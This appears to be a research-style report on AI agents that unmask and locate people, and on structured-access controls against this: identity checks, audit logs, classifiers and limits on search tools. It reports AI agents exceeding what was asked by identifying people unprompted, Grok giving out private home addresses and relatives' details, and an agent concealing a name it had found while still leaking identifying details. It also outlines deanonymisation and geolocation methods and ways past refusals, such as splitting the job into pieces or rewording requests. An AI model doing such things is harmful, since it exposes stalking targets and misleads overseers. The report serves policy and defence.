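# Structured access for people-finding by AI agents: tiers, identity checks and audit logs

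## People-finding by AI agents and the idea of structured access

People-finding means learning who someone is, or where and how to reach them, from a photo, a text, a name or some other trace. Investigators, police officers and curious neighbours have long done it by hand. AI agents, meaning language models that can search the web and act on what they find, can now do much of the same work in minutes for a few dollars. One proposed response is structured access, in which users prove who they are, give a reason for searching, and have their searches logged for someone to review later.

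Suppose a user pastes a dozen forum posts into an AI agent and writes, "Find out who wrote these posts and where they live." The user could be a stalker looking for a former partner who has moved away and now writes under a pseudonym, or a journalist investigating an account that spreads forged documents. It could also be a process server, who delivers court papers and knows the defendant in a libel case only by a username, or a fraud victim looking for a seller who took the money and vanished. The request would be the same in all four cases, and so would the answer if the agent succeeded. Chatbots also can't be counted on to refuse surveillance requests in general. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) put 55 such requests to ChatGPT in plain language, and it gave substantive guidance for 33.

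### Identification and location

The request combines two tasks. Identification means linking a trace, here a set of posts, to a name. Location means finding a known person's street address, workplace, phone number or some other way to reach them. Many searches involve only one of these tasks, and the possible harms differ. A stranger can use the author's name to embarrass them or get them fired, and their address to turn up at their door.

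Identification can run from an anonymous account to a real name, or from a known person to their anonymous account. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, associate the first with doxxing, the publication of someone's private details against their will. The second is closer to what a stalker does. An adversary can also connect two pseudonymous accounts without learning the owner's name, which still removes much of the owner's anonymity.

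A name is often enough to begin locating someone. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, describes a test in which the technology site Futurism typed names into Grok, xAI's chatbot. Of 33 people who were not public figures, Grok gave a correct and current home address for at least 10 and a current work address for four others. At least some of the home addresses came from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data.

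### Who has a good reason, and who gets hurt

The legitimate uses are ordinary enough, and they differ in what the searcher already has and still needs.

| Use | What the searcher usually has | What the searcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a missing person | Name, photo, last known place | A location, or proof that the person is safe |
| Checking for fraud | A phone number, a profile, a payment account | The real identity behind it |
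| Reporting | Posts, a photo, a video | A name, then a way to ask for comment |
| Serving court papers | A name | An address |
| Searching for oneself | One's own name and face | A picture of what strangers can find |
| Safety before a date | A first name and some photos | Confirmation that the person is who they claim to be |

Hardly anyone in the table needs the full answer to the forum-post request. The process server usually has the name already. Someone vetting a date wants to know that the face and name match, and doesn't need a home address. Requests to find missing persons are harder to handle, because adults sometimes disappear on purpose and an abusive husband can convincingly pose as a worried relative. A careful service would pass on a message and let the missing person decide whether to reply.

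The worst harms involve location. Sherman writes that for decades abusers have bought addresses from people-search sites, which scrape public records and sell them for a few dollars or less, rarely with any serious background check. Abusers have used these addresses to stalk, harass, intimidate, assault and murder people, mostly women. For a survivor who has moved to get away from an abuser, one correct search result can reveal the new address. Sherman also sees the pattern spreading to political violence, with attackers looking up the homes of public servants.

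People-finding can also cause harm without anyone going to the person's home. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks from language models, includes impersonation and account theft among these harms, since a pet's name or a first school may be the answer to a security question. If an agent names the wrong person, an angry crowd may target a bystander.

### What an agent adds to a search engine

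An AI agent does nearly all the work that a search engine leaves to the user. With a search engine, the user has to think up the queries, open the results, notice when two of them describe the same person, and decide when the evidence is good enough.

The system that Lermen and colleagues built first condenses the posts into a profile of stated and inferred facts, for example that the writer is a nurse in a port city who trained abroad and keeps greyhounds. It then writes a search prompt from the profile. The agent searches the web repeatedly, lists candidates, compares sources, and either names someone or abstains. Each attempt cost the researchers between $1 and $4 and took minutes, whereas a human investigator might need hours.

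Lermen and colleagues stress that a skilled investigator would spot the same clues, but following them up now takes less effort. People who post under pseudonyms have relied on practical obscurity, the assumption that unmasking them is possible in theory but takes too much effort to be worthwhile. Sherman makes a similar argument about addresses. To get a paper record from a government filing cabinet, a stalker has to know roughly where the target lives and go there in person, but finding the digitised version takes only a name and perhaps an approximate age.

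An AI agent's ability to find people comes mostly from its search tool and little from the model's memory. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) compared models, agents and human experts at compiling profiles of people. DeepSeek V3 without web access found an average of only 2.9 web addresses and facts, while an agent built on GPT-4o produced a far fuller profile in about five minutes. A provider can therefore control people-finding by limiting and recording searches, without retraining the model. But anyone else who connects a capable model to a search tool has most of what they need to find people without those controls.

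### Shevlane's middle course

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the term for a way of deploying AI that lies between open release and withholding. Under open release, the developer publishes the model and cannot take it back, and anyone can run it, retrain it and remove its safety features. Withholding the model, or training it to refuse people-finding requests, blocks fraud victims as well as stalkers. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it there under conditions that allow some uses and not others.

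Shevlane argues that developers can't publish only the harmless parts of how a technology works, because people either know too little to use it at all or know enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

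Shevlane divides the controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what and how. Some are built into the software, and others are procedures, such as vetting users or setting quotas. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. One of Shevlane's early examples is a people-finding tool. Google's cloud service for image analysis recognises the faces of only a fixed set of celebrities, and Google also limits who can use the feature.

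Structured access fits people-finding less well than it fits a single dangerous model. A people-finding agent combines a language model, a search tool and a lot of public data, and the provider does not control the data. A blocked user can rebuild the same function from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, without copying anything from the provider. Switching to another tool that gives the same result is called displacement. Refusals have the same weakness, because the user can look elsewhere. Google's Gemini refused to give Sherman someone's home address, but it listed people-search sites by name when Sherman asked where else to look.

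Shevlane also responds to the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. One reply is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Another is that open access does not spread power evenly either. Handcuffs, for example, are widely available but mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them, and employees cannot put their boss under AI surveillance. The second reply seems only partly true of people-finding, since an employee can look up where the boss lives and a lone blogger can unmask an official. Giving access to police forces and banks but not to private individuals would take a real capability away from people with little power, as well as from stalkers.

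### Tiers, identity checks and logs

An access tier is a set of permissions that a class of users receives after meeting the tier's conditions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes registration, identity verification and usage monitoring for its more capable systems. It gives the usual rationale that these measures make someone identifiable accountable for what happens and provide a way to intervene.

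The identity check is called know your customer (KYC), a term from banking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes such checks for buyers of large amounts of computing power, defines KYC as verifying both the identity and the intent of clients. For people-finding, it is better to use the term only for identity, because a passport scan establishes who a user is but not why they want an address. A credentialed user is one whose identity, and sometimes profession or employer, the provider has checked.

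An audit log is a record of who searched for what, when and for what stated reason, kept for later review. It depends on the identity check, because without one the searcher may be recorded only as a throwaway email address.

### The chain of controls

Put together, these parts make a chain of eight steps.

1. Request. The user asks for a name, an address or both. Sometimes the product makes the first move. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, reports on a woman who shared a video of herself singing with her daughter, after which Meta AI began prompting her to look into her own family.
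2. Sorting. A request classifier, a model that grades requests by risk, decides which ones the agent answers, which it refuses and which go on for further checks. Users can try to slip past it. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier researcher who got around a model's safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces.
3. Identity check. The provider verifies who the user is.
4. Purpose check. The user states a reason, and the provider compares it with its permissible purposes, the reasons that the law or its own rules accept. A process server might supply a case number.
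5. Limited search. The agent looks only for what the purpose requires. The process server gets an address for the defendant and does not learn where the defendant's children go to school.
6. Log. The system records the search. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a test of how well search-enabled agents re-identify people from anonymised interviews, found that identifying information can come out in what an agent retrieves as well as in what it finally answers. A log of final answers alone would therefore miss some of the exposure.
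7. Review. A person or a program goes through the log for signs of abuse, such as one user searching for the same woman every week.
8. Sanction. The provider warns, suspends or bans the user, or goes to the police.

Steps two to five can prevent a disclosure, but the last three can only deter or punish one, because nobody can take back an address that a stalker has already read.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders better AI than attackers, groups the technical measures into identity, control over what the model will do, and monitoring. A check on the user's purpose does not clearly fit any of these categories. A security tester can often show good faith by proving that they own the system under test or have its owner's permission. Someone searching for a person has no equivalent proof, because the person who could give permission is usually the one they cannot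 find.

Much of the evidence on these controls comes from face search engines, because the public has used them to identify people for years and both abuses and attempted fixes have come to light. Much of the rest comes from cybersecurity, because AI companies have put capable models behind identity checks there.

### No credentialed tier yet

As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not advertise a credentialed tier for people-finding. It is unclear whether xAI, Meta or Microsoft does.

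OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already use structured access in other fields. OpenAI runs two cybersecurity tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. For biology, it takes applications from vetted organisations through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Individuals who want its trusted cyber access must pass government ID and KYC checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Google's restricted programme for cyber defence, Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, includes due diligence checks. Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

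The companies apply general rules to people-finding, with some exceptions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, forbids users to unmask or locate people in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them, but allows for journalism. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid profiling individuals using their private or sensitive information without authorisation, require the company's approval for police use, and allow case-by-case exceptions for specific partners. The journalist with the forum posts is therefore within Anthropic's rules but has no verification programme in which to prove it, and a stalker who claims to be a journalist can open the same kind of account.

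## How agents identify people, and how well

How useful an agent is to the journalist or the stalker depends on how often it finds the right person. Researchers have measured this with forum users, interviewees and photos. Their tests also suggest where in a search a provider could step in.

### Four steps from posts to a name

Lermen and colleagues break the work of identifying people into four steps. They outline the method but have withheld their matching code and data, because releasing them would make it trivial to unmask real users.

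1. Extract. A language model reads an account's posts, discards the ones that reveal nothing about the author, and condenses the rest into a short profile. A city, a profession or an unusual hobby is worth keeping. A habit of swearing is not, because too many people share it.
2. Search. Software turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares this list with those of all the candidates and keeps the closest ones, for instance the top 100 out of 89,000.
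3. Reason. A language model compares the shortlist with the profile and picks the likeliest candidate, or none. A stronger model then checks that one pairing. Several nurses may live in the port city, but perhaps only one of them keeps greyhounds.
4. Calibrate. The model attaches a confidence score to each match, and the attacker throws away every match below some cut-off.

An agent on the open web does much the same, except that a search engine supplies the candidates and the agent decides when to stop searching.

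The choice of cut-off trades recall against precision. Recall is the share of all targets that a method correctly identifies, and precision is the share of the names it gives that are correct. A stricter cut-off removes weak guesses, which raises precision, but some of those guesses were right, so recall falls. Someone trying to unmask a single person may accept low precision and check the name by hand. Low precision is worse for bystanders, because every wrong name belongs to a person who had nothing to do with the posts.

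### Forum users and interviewees

To score such a method, researchers need people whose names they already know. Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model removed the names, links and handles that directly identified them, but kept broader details such as a university, an age group or a hobby. From what remained, the agent correctly named 226 users, named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for 86. Recall was 226 out of 338, or 67%, and precision was 226 out of 251, or 90%.

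Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link a forum account to their CV are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users, so the 67% figure is probably too high for the writer of the forum posts in the earlier example. Results also varied with what people wrote about. On Reddit, the agent identified 13 of 25 academics, with 72% precision, but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, with 90% precision. Many in the second group discussed software in general terms and never mentioned an employer or a project.

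A set of interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 is a more realistic test, because the company had already removed some identifying details to protect the participants. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works. Lermen and colleagues then ran their agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It named 11, and the researchers accepted nine after checking by hand. Even those nine are uncertain, because there is no list of the participants' real names to check against. Scientists who describe a published project also more or less cite it, which most people never do when they talk about their work. *AgentDoxx* covered all 1,250 interviews in the set, most of them with people in other jobs, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up over repeated searches.

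Agents can also identify people from old data. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 40 search histories from a set that AOL released in 2006. They chose histories with repeated searches related to the same places, jobs or interests. For 10 of the 40, the agent produced a name that the researchers could confirm from public evidence.

### Finding one account in a crowd

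Lermen and colleagues tested the search a stalker would run, which starts from a known person and looks for their secret account. They tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. For comparison, they adapted a well-known 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The adapted version compares fixed attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages.

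At 99% precision, the older method found 0.1% of the people. Embedding search alone found 4.4%, and adding a reasoning step, in which a language model read profiles side by side, raised this to 45.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from this step, which is roughly what a recruiter might ask a chatbot to do with CVs.

A larger pool of candidates protects the target less than one might expect. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, and Lermen and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that it would be about 45% with a million. How much the target has written seems to matter more. In a test on film fans, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments into two profiles and tried to match them. They matched 3.1% of users whose profiles shared one film and 48.1% of users whose profiles shared ten or more.

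In these tests every account had a match to find. Many real searches have none, because the person isn't among the candidates, and then any name the agent gives is wrong. Lermen and colleagues write the effect on precision as a formula:

precision = pT / (pT + pW + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of accounts that have a match. Among those accounts, T is the share the method identifies correctly and W is the share for which it names the wrong person. F is the share of accounts without a match for which it names someone anyway. Suppose that 1% of accounts have a match, and that the method identifies 60% of them correctly, names no one for the other 40%, and names someone for 1% of the accounts without a match. Precision is then 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0099), or about 38%, so most of the people it names are the wrong ones. An attacker can increase precision by raising the cut-off for naming someone.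 On Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues could hold precision at 90% even when only one account in 10,000 had a match, although recall dropped to about 9%.

### What comes from search and what from memory

Li later co-wrote *AgentDoxx*, which uses made-up interviews so that agents' answers can be checked against a list of correct identities. The real interviews have no such list. *AgentDoxx* starts from 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users take questions from the public. One language model collected facts from the web pages they had linked to. Another wrote an interview about AI at work that each person might have given, with direct identifiers left out or removed. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The search tool hid all results from the forum, so the agents could not look up the original posts.

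The tests covered 15 configurations of nine models. The best five named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews, and two of those five ran on the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. An answer counted as correct if any name in it was right, which somewhat overstates the agents' accuracy. For most of the strong models, the confidence ratings they gave were a good guide to which guesses were right. Among the six best configurations with search, keeping only the guesses the model had marked as high-confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

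Agents failed mostly because they never reached the right page. Once the target's name appeared in a search result, the agent identified the person in 91.2% of cases, but no configuration returned a result with the name in more than 53.3% of interviews. Averaged over all configurations, high-confidence recall was 51% for professors and 6% for actors. A professor's employer, field and publications are all indexed and together point to one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

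Three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) still identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees with search switched off. This qualifies the finding in *Profiling for Pennies* that a model without web access knows very little about people. Kimi K3 often seemed to recognise the person first and search afterwards. In 184 interviews it put the right name into a query before any search result had shown it, and it could still identify 81% of those people without search. The largest groups among the 822 were journalists, filmmakers and company founders, who leave more traces in training data than most people. Memory probably helps much less in identifying a private person, though *AgentDoxx* did not test this.

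### Locating photos

General models can also work out where someone took a photo, which used to require a practised investigator or a dedicated tool such as GeoSpy. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) have the model first list the visible clues without guessing a place. The model then narrows the location from country to region, city, neighbourhood and street, using web search to check its guesses. In one photo of a shopping street, the signs of three retailers were enough to find the development in Austin, Texas, where all three have shops.

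As recently as June 2025, the models were not clearly better than older tools. Bellingcat, a group of online investigators, reported in GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* that Google Lens beat most of them in 500 trials that month, although ChatGPT o4-mini-high came first. Researchers have also run larger tests. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed et al., 2025) compared 25 models on four sets of photos. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu et al., 2025) used 500 photos taken in California, including selfies and pictures of homes. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) used 6,000 photos from Flickr and gave the models no tools.

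| Test | Photos | Best model | Share placed close to the true spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grainge and colleagues | Resembling social media posts, most with visible text | GPT-4.1 | 61% within 1 km |
| Luo and colleagues | Californian streets, homes and selfies | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.7% within 564 m |
| Anthropic | Geotagged Flickr photos from all continents | Claude Mythos Preview | 23.7% within 1 km |
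| Shi and colleagues | Ordinary outdoor scenes without landmarks | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% within 1 km |

The photos differ too much between rows to show a trend over time. GPT-4.1 did very well on the first set but placed only 11.6% of ordinary street views within 100 km of their true locations. Visible text helps a great deal. Shi and colleagues found that signs were among the clues in 69% of the photos that their method placed within a kilometre.

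The models do well compared with people. Luo and colleagues also tested 268 people without special training, who came within 564 metres for 6% of the photos. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km, against 151 km for the top players of GeoGuessr, a game about guessing locations from street images. This comparison is rough because the players had different pictures and could look around in them.

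Web search and a methodical approach both help locate photos. Shi and colleagues placed 7.6% of photos within a kilometre of where they were taken by simply asking GPT-5-mini, 11.1% by letting it search the web, and 17.0% with their full method, which cost about 12 cents a photo. A guess that close would help a stalker choose between five people of the same name on a people-search site, though it doesn't give an address.

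Posts can also reveal where someone lives. Anthropic gave six models one week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users in a 2010 dataset. For 135 users, or 8%, at least one model came within a kilometre of their likely home. Most of the 135 had mentioned a dormitory, a venue or a street, and Anthropic attributes 23 of the results to lucky guesses. The models also regularly tried to identify users in order to locate them, although they had not been asked to identify anyone. In one case, two models took a surname from a memorial post for a grandmother and searched surname or genealogy records. They found the family's metropolitan area but missed the user's home by about 90 km.

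### Telling the agent not to

The simplest control is an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a provider puts before every conversation. *AgentDoxx* added one telling the agents not to identify anyone or help others do so. It tested this on 143 interviews in which at least one configuration had already succeeded, so the starting accuracy is higher than the figures above. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a bigger drop than any change to the interviews themselves achieved. Masking names and places with standard software, for example, only reduced it to 62.0%.

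The average hides large differences between models.

| Model | Correct without the instruction | Correct with it | Name in search results despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest effort | 95.1% | 0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.5% | 0% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 57% |

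In most interviews, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept searching until it had the name and then left it out of its answer, so it looks as safe as GPT-5.6 Terra if one reads only the answers. Across all models, 37% of the answers that withheld the name came from runs that had already retrieved it, and 58% of them still described the person by occupation, institution, field or other telling details. One answer gave a research fellow's field, unusual job title and two named institutions, which together would work as a search query for the name.

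A privacy instruction can also make an agent worse at harmless work. Ko and colleagues gave agents ordinary analysis tasks on anonymised records, along with a second source that contained names. Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases without being asked. A privacy instruction suppressed this linking, but the agents then did worse on their assigned tasks.

### Where a control could act

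Platforms and users can take some precautions themselves. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast anyone can download user data, detect scraping and restrict bulk exports. Users can protect themselves a little by altering photos before they post them. Shi and colleagues built a tool that changes a few small clues in a photo, such as a road sign, and the share of photos that Gemini 3 Flash located to within a kilometre fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. These measures don't help with posts and photos that are already public. For those, a provider can act at four points in the agent's run.

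A check on the user's request would catch someone who pastes in forum posts and asks outright for the author's name and address, but it would miss someone who splits the job up, as Li did. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block this misuse, because their own method uses only summarising, searching and ranking, all of which people also do for innocent reasons. *AgentDoxx* supports this. A version of its attack on the Anthropic interviews never mentioned identification and only looked for public works that fitted the descriptions, yet it still found 27 of the 43 matches. A check on requests would also miss the cases in Ko and colleagues' test, where the user was not trying to identify anyone.

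Requests about photos are even harder to screen because they can be as short as "Where is it?", which is what Luo and colleagues asked their models. Llama Guard 4, a model that screens inputs for danger, consistently labelled their photos as safe. Some chatbots did withhold addresses without a separate filter. GPT-4o initially gave an address for only 13% of the photos, but it answered for 74% of the rest after the researchers reworded the request.

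**The search tool.** A provider can inspect, limit or block each query before it is sent. Anthropic did this in its Twitter test, where a monitor rejected any query that contained a user's pseudonym or copied a stretch of a post. A filter could also stop queries that combine a private person's name with "home address", but it would miss searches that describe the person without naming them, such as one for a nurse in a port city who trained abroad. Even the models that most often searched for the target by name did so in only about 42% of the *AgentDoxx* interviews.

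Another reason a cap on the number of searches looks weak is that agents can identify many people quickly. GPT-5.6 Terra at its lowest effort identified 38.9% of the interviewees, taking an average of 13 seconds each. The five best configurations scored almost the same, although some took six times as long as others. Controls on search also don't affect what a model has memorized in training.

Software could remove names and addresses from retrieved web pages before the model reads them, or end the run when a page appears to match a private individual. This seems the most promising place to intervene, because agents rarely fail once they have the right page. It would miss material the user supplies, such as a downloaded member list to compare with the posts, and people the model can identify from its training alone. An agent that can't read names would also be of little use for ordinary research,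 since most pages with names on them are news stories, staff directories and the like.

A final check on the agent's answer can withhold a person's name or make a location less precise. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) proposes a version for photos, in which the model gives a precise location for a public landmark and a vaguer one for a private home. But a check on the answer would miss a description that identifies someone without naming them, or a partial answer that identifies someone only when the user combines it with others. It also comes too late in any product that shows users the pages its agent has opened, since a headline may contain the name.

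## How AI companies sort requests to find someone

A company has to decide which searches it objects to before it can apply any controls. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta all have written rules relevant to people-finding. These rules forbid different things, and most depend on something the company can't observe, such as the user's reason for searching or the target's consent.

### What the rules forbid

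A usage policy lists things that users agree not to do. It doesn't determine what the model will answer, so a company can forbid stalking while its chatbot still gives out people's addresses.

The current policies of OpenAI and Anthropic took effect in November 2026, while Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is nearly two years old. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, covers Grok. Meta has separate rules for different products, including the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* for an open-weight model and a policy for developers of smart-glasses apps. Meta (2026) updated the smart-glasses policy in September.

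| Policy | What it forbids | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" private or sensitive information without the person's authorisation | Case by case, for approved partners |
| Anthropic | Using the model to "identify, unmask, or locate people" from pseudonymous activity in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them | Journalism, fraud checks that people have agreed to, legal research by police and courts |
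| Google | Anything that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" | Possible for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit is large |
| SpaceXSI | "Stalking, doxing, or phishing" | None listed |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Collecting or inferring private information about people, including their identity, without a legal right to it | None beyond that right |
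| Meta, smart glasses | "Unique identification of people" by face or voice | Approved uses, such as accessibility apps |

These rules treat the forum-post request from the start of the report differently. Anthropic's policy depends on the user's purpose, so it allows giving the address to the process server but not to the stalker. OpenAI's depends on the target's authorisation, which a process server is unlikely to get from a defendant. An address that already appears in court or property records might not count as private, but OpenAI's policy doesn't say.

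Google's wording covers following someone for weeks more clearly than looking up an address once, though the policy also bars violations of privacy rights in general. SpaceXSI doesn't define doxing, and the privacy violations it lists are things like fake nudes and impersonation.

Purpose has become more important in Anthropic's rules. An older policy forbade businesses to gather information on someone to "report on their identity", which on its face would have covered the journalist. The current policy still has one clause that applies whatever the purpose, which bars users from tracking a person without consent by monitoring their location, movements or online activities. The clause expressly includes monitoring in police investigations. Flat rules like this can hinder official users. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relays a report that law enforcement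 agencies felt stifled by an earlier version. Anthropic now reserves the right to set different contract terms for some government customers.

Some of the rules on faces follow the law. OpenAI bans real-time biometric identification in public places and face recognition databases built without consent. The database ban also appears in OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s prohibited practices requirements*, a help page on what European law prohibits. Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* reports that Meta removed six prohibitions from its global terms for Meta AI in 2026, including a ban on scraping face images to build recognition databases. The newsletter could not determine whether Meta had kept them in its regional terms.

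Companies disclose less about how they enforce their rules than about the rules themselves. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten developers surveyed by Stanford researchers in 2023 published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. Only two gave users any justification when they enforced the rules against them.

### GPT-4 and faces

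OpenAI faced a version of the people-finding problem in 2023, while preparing to let GPT-4 answer questions about images. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that the model could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. Unlike the face search companies Clearview AI and PimEyes, it did not match faces against photos from across the web. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reported that the company was holding the feature back because some jurisdictions require consent for using biometric data.

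The decision went against the interests of people with an unusually good reason to want the feature. Be My Eyes, an app for blind and partially sighted people, was already testing GPT-4 for describing photos. During the test, the app stopped describing people's faces, citing privacy. The New York Times quoted a blind tester who was disappointed and felt entitled to the same information as a sighted person. OpenAI later said it was working on letting the app describe faces without naming anyone.

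A blind person at a party who asks an app who is standing there wants to know only what a sighted person could see, such as that a colleague has walked in. A man photographing a stranger on a train would send the model much the same picture and question. OpenAI had no way to tell the two requests apart, so it refused both.

Meta's policy for smart glasses includes a small structured access scheme. Developers generally may not use the glasses to identify people by face or voice, but Meta can approve specific uses in advance, and gives accessibility apps as an example. Meta approves the app and its use case. The policy does not require wearers to show Meta that they are blind, so any such check would be up to the developer.

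### What a trained refusal can take into account

A provider can apply its rules in the model itself, in a separate classifier, or in the tools that the agent may call. The most familiar method is trained refusal, in which the model learns during training to decline some requests and answer others. The model then decides whether to answer each request based on the conversation, including any photos, the provider's standing instructions and the search tool's results.

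Besides granting or refusing a request to find someone, the model can suggest an alternative. If a user asks for an old friend's address, for example, it can offer to draft a message that the friend is free to ignore. But it can't check anything the user tells it, such as a claim to be a missing woman's brother.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on violence and self-harm in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intention but the whole conversation can. Stalking could follow the same pattern. A user might ask how to get over a breakup, then how to view a private Instagram account, and some time later where a certain woman works, which would look like an ordinary question in a new chat.

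OpenAI uses information from outside the current chat in two ways. A system it calls safety context combines warning signs from several conversations. The company has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. As a result, two people can already get different answers to the same question because of what OpenAI believes about them. Neither measure would help much against a stalker who opens a new account, since the account has no history.

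Training can fail even when the intention is clear. OpenAI tests the model against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals, with the other safeguards switched off. In the hardest version, an automated attacker adapts to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. That is a sensible standard for people-finding too, because a stalker needs only one answer. But OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, so good scores on it don't show that the model would refuse to reveal someone's address. Adding a standing instruction doesn't reliably solve this, since some models in *AgentDoxx* kept naming people despite one.

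### What a classifier adds

A request classifier can check the main model's answers as well as users' requests. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company's classifiers are versions of Claude prompted or trained to detect particular violations. A provider can tighten a classifier without retraining its main model. It can also run one over an account's past requests to look for patterns, such as repeated searches for women in the same town.

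Classifiers usually work alongside human reviewers. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on how the company finds violations, describes a mix of automated systems and human review that looks for attempts to violate privacy, among other things. Neither a classifier nor a reviewer can be certain what a user intends, and Anthropic tells its users that a blocked request does not by itself mean they have broken the rules.

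The provider also may not know whose request it is classifying. Many people use a model through another company's app, which sends their requests over an API, a connection between the two companies' software. If a dating-safety app works this way, the provider knows the app's developer but may know nothing about the person typing. Meta's API terms, in the August 2026 version recorded by ConductAtlas, make developers responsible for their users' compliance and let Meta keep content to detect violations.

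OpenAI used to deal with this partly through advance approval. In November 2022, according to its changelog, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and moved to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. Its newest policy requires approval again in one relevant case, for services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but not for ordinary apps that only use a model for their features.

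The developer of an open-weight model may have no requests to classify. For example, Meta receives none from someone who runs Llama 4 on their own computer, so its rule against inferring people's identities depends on the user's willingness to obey it and on Meta's ability to discover violations some other way.

### What limits on tools add

A provider can also restrict what an agent is able to do, regardless of the model's or classifier's output. It can block people-search sites, cap the number of searches, or disable the search tool for a particular user. After pre-release tests suggested that the tool that lets Claude operate a computer could help spammers, Anthropic built a way to disable that tool for accounts that show signs of misuse.

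Controls on the search tool matter because an agent can retrieve information that never appears in its answer. For agents in general, OpenAI's system card scores the actions a model takes as well as its final response. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies the company's rules to agents' actions, including monitoring someone's movements or online activities without notification or consent.

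The user's purpose is even harder to infer from a query than from a conversation. A block on people-search sites applies whatever the purpose, so it stops process servers as well as stalkers. Users can't easily argue their way past the block, but those with a good reason are also shut out unless the provider lifts it for users it has checked.

### Tests and failures since late 2025

Grok's answers showed that a written rule does little on its own. In December 2025, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, by Harrison Dupré, reported a Futurism test of 33 names in which Grok gave out private people's home addresses. Most prompts were little more than a name and the word "address". Seven answers gave an outdated home address, and Grok flatly refused only once.

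It also gave information the reporters had not requested, such as phone numbers, emails and the names and addresses of relatives. In a dozen cases it returned details of people other than the one they were looking for.

xAI's terms already prohibited "violating a person's privacy" at the time. The model card for Grok, the company's document on how the model should behave, mentioned filters that reject certain classes of harmful requests. As Harrison Dupré notes, it did not list requests for personal information among them. The rule existed, in other words, but the model had apparently not learned to apply it and the published list gave the filters no reason to. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparably simple requests, so the problem was not an unavoidable result of connecting a chatbot to a search engine.

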